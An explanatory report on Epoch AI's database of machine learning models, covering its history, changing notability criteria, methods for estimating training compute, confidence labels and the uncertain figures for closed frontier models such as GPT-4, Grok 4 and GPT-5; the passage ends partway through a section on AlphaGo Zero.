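# Epoch AI's Notable AI Models database: its history, revisions and reliability as evidence

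## What the database records and how it has grown since 2021

Epoch AI's Notable AI Models database is a public dataset that lists the training computation, number of parameters and amount of training data for machine learning models. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, maintains the database and lets anyone reuse it under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the documentation page that defines the fields, the database held 3,731 models in late November 2026. Epoch marks 1,128 of them as notable, for reasons such as heavy citation, high training cost or state-of-the-art results. The best-known claim based on the data is that the computation used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year.

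The reason for counting computation, or compute, comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). AI progress depends on algorithms, data and compute, and OpenAI chose compute as by far the easiest to quantify, since a reader of a technical paper can often work out how many arithmetic operations the training took. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) went a little further and treated compute as a proxy for progress, citing studies that link the scale of models to their performance. The proxy is rough, because OpenAI also listed noteworthy results that had needed only modest compute. Some regulatory frameworks now apply fixed compute thresholds, and Epoch AI notes that these include 10^23 operations, its own cut-off for a "large-scale" model.

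### What an entry contains

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how staff fill in the figures, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. For older models that worked in whole numbers, it counts integer operations instead. It makes no adjustment for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although modern chips do 16-bit operations much faster.

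Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the released model. It excludes earlier trial runs and failed attempts, mainly because developers rarely publish them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. Epoch's documentation is slightly inconsistent about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. *Records* defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, whereas *Estimation* assigns fine-tuning to a separate column.

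Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, which in a neural network are the weights and biases. Dataset size is the number of distinct examples in the training data, and its unit depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, its documentation from early 2024, specifies images for an image classifier, words for a language model and timesteps for a reinforcement learning system. Repeated passes over the same data do not increase the dataset size; a separate field records the number of passes, or epochs.

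Epoch uses Meta's language model Llama 2-70B as its worked example because the model is unusually well documented. The right-hand column below shows how many of the 3,731 models have a value for each field.

| Field | Llama 2-70B | Models with a value |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 | 3,718 |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 2,377 |
| Training compute | about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,429 |
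| Training hardware | NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | 1,199 |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 860 |
| Epochs | 1 | 809 |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 558 |
| Training cost (2023 dollars) | $1.1 million | 225 |
| Citations | 16,911 | 1,484 |
| Confidence label | Confident | 3,535 |

The documentation prints the compute figure as "8.1e+0", which would be about eight operations; the exponent has evidently lost its last digits. The notes attached to the entry make clear that it should be 23. They give two separate calculations, one from chip-hours (7.7 × 10^23) and one from the model's size and its 2 trillion tokens of training text (8.4 × 10^23). A token is a word or piece of a word. Free-text notes like these are the most useful part of the database for a sceptical reader, who can see where a number came from and redo the calculation. They are available for 45% of the models.

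Only 38% of entries, including Llama 2-70B, have any figure for training compute, so an analysis of compute trends can use at most 1,429 models.

### From 15 systems to 3,731 models

The database's forerunner was a 2018 OpenAI analysis that plotted 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. A later addendum extended the series back to 1959. The analysis included only systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

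Epoch's own dataset began with parameter counts, which are easier to find than compute figures. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón were collecting them in 2021. An early call for contributors, *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, put the list at just over 100 entries. It had 139 by 1 July, when Sevilla (2021) announced it publicly in *Parameter counts in Machine Learning*. According to the full write-up, Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, the three judged notability subjectively and favoured academic papers in English, papers that stated a parameter count, and "systems we personally found interesting or impressive". They offered $5 for each mistake found or system added, up to $600 in all, and planned to add compute and dataset size next.

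The database gained training compute estimates in February 2022, when Sevilla and colleagues published a study of 123 "milestone" systems with an estimate for each. They included parts of three other collections, with permission, and judged the resulting dataset to be three times larger than any earlier one of its kind. Epoch's main page now dates the database to this paper, but an Epoch AI announcement traces it to the 2021 parameter list. The announcement seems more accurate, since the paper's requested citation for the dataset gives the year as 2021.

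The database then grew in bursts. *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, drew on 237 milestone systems in July 2022. In a later expansion, Epoch collected or edited data for more than 400 systems, and within six months it added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates. Such additions also change the mix of models. According to *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's page on selection, the 3,545 models in June 2026 included 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, and 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

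By May 2024, when Cottier and colleagues used it, the database contained 796 notable models. The following month, Epoch AI launched its "Data on AI" pages with two datasets, one of more than 800 notable models and one of more than 180 large-scale models. In July 2025, Epoch expanded the documentation from notable models to every model it had recorded, and that September it reported over 3,000 models in *Data on AI Models*.

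Comparing the "over 800" models of 2024 with the 3,731 of 2026 overstates the growth, because the earlier headline figure left out non-notable models, which Epoch had long kept in a downloadable table. The number of notable models rose by about 42%, from 796 in May 2024 to 1,128 in November 2026, but even these two figures are not fully comparable because the criteria changed in between.

The name has changed several times, so old citations can look as if they refer to different datasets:

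| Name | Where a reader meets it |
|---|---|
| Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning | Citations dated 2021 (nine named authors) or 2022 (author "Epoch"); links containing "pcd" |
| Epoch Database, or Epoch AI Database | Documentation and web pages from around early 2024; links containing "epochdb" |
| Notable AI Models | The "Data on AI" pages from June 2024; now the name of a subset |
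| Data on AI Models, or AI Models Dataset | Citations dated July 2025 or later |

The periods overlap. The *Epoch Database Guide* still told users in early 2024 to cite the data under the 2021 title.

### How Epoch keeps it up to date

Staff add entries almost daily, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*. An automated web search looks for new releases every week, and staff find others by hand. Major models should appear within two weeks of release, while less prominent ones can take months. Some additions are old models that staff have only now identified as notable, so the record for past years such as 2015 or 2020 is still growing too.

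New entries are often incomplete because staff enter whatever is easy to find and may leave the compute estimate for later. This makes the most recent months the least reliable part of any compute chart. A script updates citation counts at the start of each month from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and staff update the counts by hand for papers it doesn't list. Epoch publishes the whole table as a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet, and updates it every day to match its working copy.

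The 2024 *Guide* requires reviewers to check that the values in a new submission look reasonable next to those of similar models and to spot-check the work of new contributors, but not to redo every calculation. Anyone who finds an error can report it, and staff then correct the cell. An entry that they cannot correct gets the status "Wrong" and no longer appears in the notable view.

### The changelog and older results

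There is little public record of corrections of that kind. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had three entries. The first, from 19 June 2024, records that Epoch rewrote the documentation for the "Data on AI" launch and redefined the confidence labels as 90% intervals. On 2 May 2025, Epoch reordered the columns, clarified the rule for frontier models (those with the most training compute at release) and changed the formula for power draw. The third entry, from 22 July 2025, records that Epoch extended the documentation to all models.

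None of the three concerns an individual estimate, and none mentions the thresholds for notability. Yet the citation threshold rose from 1,000 in the 2024 *Guide* to 5,000 in the June 2026 version of *Inclusion*, which also has a training cost criterion that the *Guide* lacks. The *Guide* had its own, fuller edit history, which ran from July 2023 to February 2024 and included changes such as the renaming of "Epistemic status" to "Confidence". Today's changelog starts after that period. The full CSV has a "Last modified" column, but its timestamps don't show which cell changed or what the earlier value was.

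The best public view of changes to the database comes from Our World in Data, which charts long-run statistics and automatically compares regular copies of Epoch's data. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026) covers the eleven days from 19 to 30 August 2026. Among roughly 1,050 notable models, three appeared (MiniMax-M3, LongCat-2.0 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B), one disappeared (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813), and Qwen 3.8 Max moved from "Language" to "Multiple domains". Only one of the new models had a compute figure. The upper end of the fitted line for training compute rose by 0.6% and the growth rate stayed at 4.3 times a year; the corresponding lines for parameters and dataset size moved by about 2.5%. These shifts are small, but the period was less than a fortnight, and the comparison showed no revised compute estimates.

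Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary of the February 2022 paper, warns that the trends in the live chart no longer match those at publication. Filtering today's file for models from before 2022 would not recover the original 123 systems either. The result would include old models that Epoch added later, and it would reflect newer notability labels and current compute values.

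Anyone who wants to reproduce an older result therefore needs an older copy of the data, and several exist:

- The original Google spreadsheet, Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), is still online under the label "DEPRECATED", with separate tabs for all systems and for notable ones. Epoch retired it on 22 January 2024, so it should be close to the database of that month.
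- Cottier and colleagues put the data and code for their cost study in a public repository. This preserves the part of the database they used, not the whole.
- DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has CSV files dated 19 March 2026. Its stated row count for the full file, about 21,600, cannot be a count of models; probably it counts lines of text, and many notes run over several lines.
- Our World in Data stores each download in its original format and tracks the versions. Our World in Data's *Access archived data* explains how to retrieve an earlier one, which takes some skill with the programming tools involved. Dated copies of its charts are easier to reach: the one by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain*, for instance, has an archived version from 22 September 2025.

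The data behind the 2022 paper are the hardest to recover. The code repository of Sevilla and colleagues has the analysis scripts and a link to the database, but no numbered release that preserves the data as they stood. Epoch may have what is missing from the public copies. According to the 2024 *Guide*, a script saved the complete table to Epoch's Google Drive on the first day of every month, so a researcher could reasonably ask Epoch for a particular month's copy.

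## Which models count as notable

Epoch uses one test to decide whether a model enters the database and another to decide whether it is labeled "notable". Fewer than a third of entries have the label, but most of the published trend figures use only those entries.

The entry criteria are easy to meet. Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning. The model must also have a component that learns, which rules out hand-written algorithms, and it must have been trained. The 2024 *Guide* didn't mention training and instead required a value in every mandatory field. That was a weak requirement, since the only mandatory fields were the name, the publication date and an automatic timestamp.

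Under the rules of June 2026, a model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training compute cost of more than $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models);
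- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as any of the above, in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

### Benchmarks, history and discretion

Whether a model was state of the art is harder to determine than its citation count. Epoch wants good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence at the time for a task of genuine interest. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue that presents the benchmark as a key result. Because ten submissions from three groups are enough, a model can qualify by outperforming a small number of competitors. This matters for the compute trends because a new model trained with little compute can become notable immediately.

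Staff can also accept other evidence, such as a good study of user preferences. They count the weather model GraphCast as state of the art because its developers compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database, although that database is not a standalone benchmark.

Historical significance covers models that influenced later work without outperforming the alternatives available at the time, such as many early neural networks. Discretion covers any remaining cases, such as a model that offers the best performance for its price on an important task. The database has a field for the criteria each notable model meets, but according to Epoch AI, this field has only five possible values and discretion is not one of them, so users apparently can't filter out the models that staff chose at their discretion.

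Epoch illustrates the rules with four cases:

- *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the paper on a system that learned to play video games, qualifies. It describes a trained model, has over 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art.
- The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, also qualifies. It has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed, and its historical importance is beyond dispute.
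- *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem* fails despite its historical importance, because it is entirely theoretical and nobody trained a model for it.
- *Scaling scaling laws with board games* fails because it has few citations, used little compute and made no attempt at a record. Its subject was how performance changes with scale.

Epoch excludes the board-games example for lack of notability, which doesn't quite fit the current rules because the database now accepts models that aren't notable. The example probably dates from before July 2025, when the documentation still covered only notable models.

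### How the criteria changed

Since the 2024 *Guide*, Epoch has added a cost test and then raised the citation threshold. By October 2024, Epoch's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed high training costs among the reasons for including a model in the notable set. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, quoted the April 2025 rules as over 1,000 citations or a cost of over $1 million, with no mention of 1%. The present figures of 5,000 citations and 1% appear in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of model capabilities that used Epoch's data. An Epoch report of 30 May 2025 still referred to 1,000 citations, so the change probably came in the second half of that year.

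Epoch hasn't applied the change consistently across its website. Its main data page gave the threshold as 1,000 citations in July 2026 and still did in late November. That page also has two definitions of a notable model, only one of which includes a million-dollar cost test. The detailed documentation is probably the better guide to current practice, as it is more specific and matches what *A Rosetta Stone* quotes. The documentation doesn't make clear whether older models with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations lost their label, but a user could check by searching the CSV file for "highly cited" models with fewer than 5,000.

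Under the 1% rule, the cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive training run, but only once that run passes $100 million, because 1% of any smaller sum is below the $1 million minimum. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million, based on 246 million hours of use of NVIDIA's H100 chips at about $2 an hour. Rounding that to $500 million gives a threshold of $5 million. A second calculation, which adds chip depreciation and electricity, also gives $490 million. But both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate. If Grok 4 cost half as much, the threshold would be about $2.5 million.

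A $5 million threshold requires a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at the same price per operation, $5 million would pay for about 5 × 10^24. Llama 2-70B, at $1.1 million, would fall well below the threshold, yet Epoch's documentation still lists training cost among the criteria the model meets. Either Epoch compares each model with the most expensive one at the time of its release, or it hasn't reviewed the old labels.

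### Notable, frontier and large-scale models

Epoch publishes two other subsets, which overlap with the notable models but follow different rules.

| Subset | Rule | Does the threshold move? | Models in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | Meets any notability criterion | Only for cost | 1,128 |
| Frontier | In the top 5 by training compute at release | Yes, with each larger model | 138 |
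| Large-scale | Over 10^23 FLOP | No | 521, including possible cases |

The frontier subset has far more than five members because a model needs to rank in the top 5 only on its release date and stays in the subset when larger models overtake it. The cut-off used to be the top 10. Epoch AI gave that figure in its documentation overview in June 2026 and still gave it on the main data page in July, but by late November the cut-off was listed as the top 5 on both the main page and in *Records*. Older charts of "frontier models" therefore include some that would no longer qualify, though this makes little difference to the fitted growth rate.

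Epoch AI previously defined frontier models as those whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. Adding a batch of small models to the database could lower that average and so change which large models counted as frontier. Epoch AI switched to a simpler ranking in 2024, partly because a ranking is less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute.

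Rahman, Owen and You (2024) began the large-scale subset with *Tracking large-scale AI models*, in which they identified 81 models with training compute above 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. They searched benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages other than English. They also listed 86 "unconfirmed" models, including Claude 3 and the video generator Sora, which might have passed the threshold but whose developers had published too little for an estimate. To compile this list, they took models from 2022 onwards with unknown compute, removed any with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, and inspected the rest by hand. The 521 models in the table include such unconfirmed cases.

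Many large-scale models don't count as notable. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 2023 prices, below even the original cost threshold.

### How selection can distort the trends

Notable models are not a random sample, so their average compute may grow faster or slower than that of all models.

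Citations take years to build up, so a small new model that has set no record must wait for citations or users to qualify, whereas a very large one usually qualifies on cost as soon as it comes out. Recent years therefore contain too few small models, which raises the recent end of any trend line fitted to the average. Epoch AI has some evidence of this lag. The yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate has fallen slightly since 2021, and the decline began sooner in a copy of the database made a year earlier. Epoch AI thinks the decline mostly reflects incomplete data coverage, including developers' growing reluctance to publish training details, but accepts that part of it could be real.

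The bias from slow citations should shrink for each year as its papers gain citations and staff add the missing models. Analysts can also leave out the latest data, as Kumar and Manning did when they fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and dropped 2024 as probably incomplete. Leaving out one year may no longer be enough now that a paper needs five times as many citations.

The cost test is a more awkward problem because it in effect selects models by compute, which the database tracks. Cost is roughly compute multiplied by the price of an operation, so any model that qualifies on cost alone must have used a lot of compute. As the threshold rises, it excludes the cheaper of these models. A 2026 model that cost $3 million and met no other criterion would have been notable under the rules of April 2025, but it isn't now. Leaving out such models raises the average compute of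 recent models and steepens the trend.

A fixed threshold would have the opposite fault. As spending grew, it would admit more models that were unremarkable for their time, which would lower the recent average. The cost test did not produce the estimate that compute grows four to five times a year, because Epoch AI reached that figure in 2024 using a definition of notability that had no cost test. For later updates, a user can drop every model whose only listed criterion is training cost and refit the trend line.

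Epoch's treatment of model families has a similar effect. When a model comes in several sizes or training checkpoints, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. Meta released Llama 2 in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and on the same training text the smallest would need about a tenth of the compute of the largest. The preference makes statistical sense because it keeps one design from being counted many times. The 2024 *Guide* had a field for excluding the smaller versions from analysis. If families were equally common in every year, the practice would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But if developers now release more sizes of each model than they did in 2012, it would also make growth look somewhat faster.

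Missing models can bias the trend the other way. Developers never announced some of them, and others are in the database without a compute figure. For 2023, Epoch had 70 notable base models (models with a training run of their own, not adaptations of earlier ones) but compute values for only 44. Epoch AI argues that the largest models are generally public knowledge, and that including the notable models without compute figures would change its forecast relatively little, from 140 to 155 new models in 2030. This is a fair reply on the number of models but less convincing on the level of compute, because the missing values may be for some of the largest closed models, as the cases of Claude 3 and Sora suggested in 2024.

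The notability filter is a larger problem for studies that count models, such as forecasts of how many will exceed a regulatory threshold. Kumar and Manning warn that it biases their median forecasts low, especially for models much smaller than the leading ones. Epoch found that the true number of models at 10^23 FLOP, two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier at the time, could be four or more times its projection.

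The frontier subset avoids several of these difficulties. A model qualifies on compute alone, so inclusion doesn't depend on a cost threshold or on citations, which take time to accumulate. The preference for the largest version also matters little, because smaller versions would rarely make the top 5. The subset explicitly selects on compute, so its trend doesn't represent that of a typical model.

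The top-five rule for the frontier subset doesn't account for missing compute estimates. Epoch can't rank a model without one, so if the second-largest model of the day has no estimate, the sixth-largest moves up to fifth place and the cut-off falls. A smaller model can then enter the subset in error. One missing estimate matters more with five places than it did with ten.

### Coverage and missing values

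Epoch describes its coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, apart from the newest releases. Coverage is only fair for 2010 to 2018, a period for which the database has 131 language models and 152 vision models based on deep learning. It is probably worse for specialised areas such as audio generation. Staff found the 215 pre-2010 models mainly in textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search, so the early record is largely made up of systems that later writers thought worth remembering. Models outside deep learning are especially scarce.

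Gaps within the entries are at least as serious, since only 38% have a training compute figure. Notable models can lack one too. Of the 156 that Epoch placed above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 84 had a specific estimate.

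## How training compute is estimated and revised

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch's staff copy the number into the database. Otherwise they estimate it, either by counting the operations that training required or by working out how many operations the chips could have performed during the training run. Epoch prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, because the second method usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

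### Operation counting

For a dense neural network, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input, operation counting relies on a short formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

Running one example forward through the network takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six. For a language model, each example is a token. Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens in a single epoch, so the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

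Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the compute estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but only 22 billion active ones. Using the total would inflate the estimate more than tenfold.

The formula can also overstate the compute of small models. A layer-by-layer calculation in Epoch's documentation puts the compute of the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model, at 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula would give about 9.6 × 10^18, mainly because it includes the 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, which the model looks up but does almost no arithmetic with.

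### The hardware method

The second formula needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. Delays in memory and in the network between chips keep it well below 100%, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Training Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 chip-hours on NVIDIA A100s, which each have a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes 40% utilisation and gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The database's figure of 8.1 × 10^23 appears to be the average of this estimate and a second one.

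The results are only 9% apart, but that depends on the assumed utilisation. The hardware method would give 5.8 × 10^23 at 30% and 9.7 × 10^23 at 50%. The entry also records a utilisation of 41.9%. This is exactly 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the chips' theoretical maximum over the reported hours, so it follows from the estimate and can't be used to check it. Only 63 of the 3,731 entries have a figure for this kind of utilisation.

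Older estimates may use different assumptions. In a summary of their methods, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were unsure which rate was best. Staff may also have to guess the number format, which affects the estimate because chips run faster at lower precision. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, but didn't specify the format. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a large company had trained the model in 2020. It also assumed 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

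When Sevilla and colleagues applied both methods to a few papers, the results differed by up to about a factor of two. They were more worried about incorrect calculations, which they expected to be a significant source of error. Few people had suggested corrections since the dataset became public.

### A conflict between two entries

Epoch's figures for two Google language models show how large such an error could be. Google's researchers made FLAN 137B by fine-tuning the pretrained model behind LaMDA, a conversational system. Epoch includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the total, so FLAN and LaMDA should have nearly the same figure. Google's later PaLM and its fine-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, are both listed at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But the table that accompanies Epoch's chart of compute growth lists FLAN at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 5.6 times LaMDA's 3.6 × 10^23.

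For a model with 137 billion parameters, the formula converts FLAN's compute figure to about 2.4 trillion training tokens and LaMDA's to about 440 billion. The difference probably arises because the FLAN estimate assumes a full pass over the dataset, while the LaMDA estimate comes from hardware use in a run that ended long before the data ran out. This is an inference, since the table includes no explanation.

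The conflict matters because FLAN's figure makes it the largest model in the table from September 2021 until PaLM appeared in April 2022. With LaMDA's figure, it would rank slightly below Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which AI21 Labs released a month before FLAN.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses too little for either formula to work, Epoch may use benchmark imputation, which infers compute from test scores. Staff collect models whose compute and scores are both known and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They use these curves to estimate how much compute a typical model would need to match the scores of the model in question. They combine the results from many benchmarks, check the fit against scores they held back, and consider any evidence about the chips available to the developer.

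Epoch warns that studies of the relationship between compute and benchmark scores should exclude the compute figures it calculated from those scores. Including them would make the analysis circular, because the imputed models would tend to lie near the fitted curve and make the relationship look tighter than it is. Users can filter them out with the field "Training compute estimation method".

The method also assumes that the model being estimated turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used for comparison. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Efficiency can differ a lot even among leading models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better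 than smaller ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch's compute estimates for those two models differ by a factor of ten, and imputing compute from their scores would probably have missed most of that gap.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch labels each entry Confident, Likely or Speculative. These labels are meant to indicate a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, respectively, of the recorded one. Each entry has a single label for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, which is usually compute.

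Epoch can rate an estimate Confident even if staff had to assume the utilisation, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range, 30–50%. It rates its estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, only Likely. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which speed up matrix arithmetic. Epoch thinks these missing details could change the result by a factor of four. The recorded 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP works out to an average of about 16 trillion operations per second. With tensor cores and the 30% utilisation that Epoch assumed for ImageGPT, the total would be 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, 2.4 times as much.

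Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for GPT-4 Speculative because it inferred the training time and hardware from secondhand reports. Other Speculative estimates rely on leaks, benchmark scores or developers' vague remarks. Epoch's examples of such remarks are "months" of training and "trillions" of data points.

Taken literally, the Speculative label means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both Llama 2-70B and Grok 4. The evidence on a particular model may support a much narrower range. DataHub's copy of the data has columns for lower and upper bounds, which should be more informative than the label where Epoch has filled them in.

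Labels on older entries need extra care because they may follow earlier definitions. Before June 2024, the definitions were verbal. "Likely", for instance, meant that staff had made some assumptions but had most of the key information. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't list any review of existing labels when the definitions changed.

### Estimates for closed models

Most of the largest models are closed, so the estimates at the top of the compute chart are based on the weakest evidence. The table below compares the growth chart with other published estimates.

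| Model | Growth chart (FLOP) | Other estimates (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 (Epoch, 2024) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 (Epoch, 2024) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 (Epoch) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 (Epoch) |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | about 3 × 10^26 (outside estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4 | not included | 1.5 × 10^26 (Epoch) |
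| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | about 5 × 10^26 (Epoch, 2026) |
| GPT-5 | not included | about 5 × 10^25 (Epoch's median) |

The training compute estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra have hardly changed since Epoch AI used them in its 2024 study of compute growth. This is weak evidence that they are right, since an estimate also stays the same when nobody publishes information that could correct it.

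The main evidence for the training compute of Anthropic's Claude models is their cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI imputes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to the model from benchmark scores, a third more than the estimate in its growth chart. Amodei's remark is consistent with either estimate. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip and 40% utilisation, $30 million would pay for about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

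Epoch used a similar comment about cost to place Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26. The chart's figure is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. Epoch labels Claude Opus 4 Speculative. Epoch's reasoning is mostly that Opus is larger than the Sonnet models, so Anthropic almost certainly trained it with more compute.

*How to update if pre training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, made by the hardware method. It assumes that OpenAI ran 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1.5 times Epoch's figure. The chip count and run length are both assumed, so the estimate shows only that Epoch's figure is plausible.

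Grok 4's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is high for the 246 million H100-hours in Epoch's cost calculation. Those hours would produce that much compute only if the chips ran at about 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is above the range Epoch considers typical. At 30–50% utilisation, the total would be 2.6–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training partly in a faster, lower-precision format could explain the difference, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the chip-hours.

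### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch's median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of its figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the total was probably below 10^26 FLOP, though it depends on how much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) OpenAI did. With GPT-5, OpenAI broke with its past practice of using around 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

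Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data (pretraining). Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training methods for "reasoning" models that let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pretraining with the new methods, and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate because the data were limited and the effect varies by benchmark.

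To explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, Epoch argues that doing so would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training data than OpenAI had time for, with Anthropic's models ahead at coding and customers expecting a GPT-5. Epoch infers this from circumstances, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. But the conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is more certain than either estimate, because it holds even if both are wrong by the same factor.

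Reinforcement learning also makes future estimates harder. Much of the training time goes to generating attempts at a task, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so applying the usual 30–50% utilisation to those hours would overstate the compute. Counting operations is also difficult, because an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model generated.

### The leading models of 2026

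Epoch's public summary pages contain no compute figure for the leading closed models of 2026. The growth chart's newest entry dates from September 2025, and its text gives the database size as about 2,700 models, so its table is probably an old copy. A more recent Epoch overview, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Other developers may have exceeded Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP without disclosing enough for Epoch to estimate their compute.

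Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* announces an opinion piece that calls on researchers and engineers to report their compute consistently, and points them to a calculator for working it out.

### The AlphaGo Zero revision

The largest known revision concerns AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Sevilla and colleagues cited an earlier finding that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero would have used about 2 × 10^23. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, which would be 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at AlexNet's current figure. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues still named AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10^23 FLOP.

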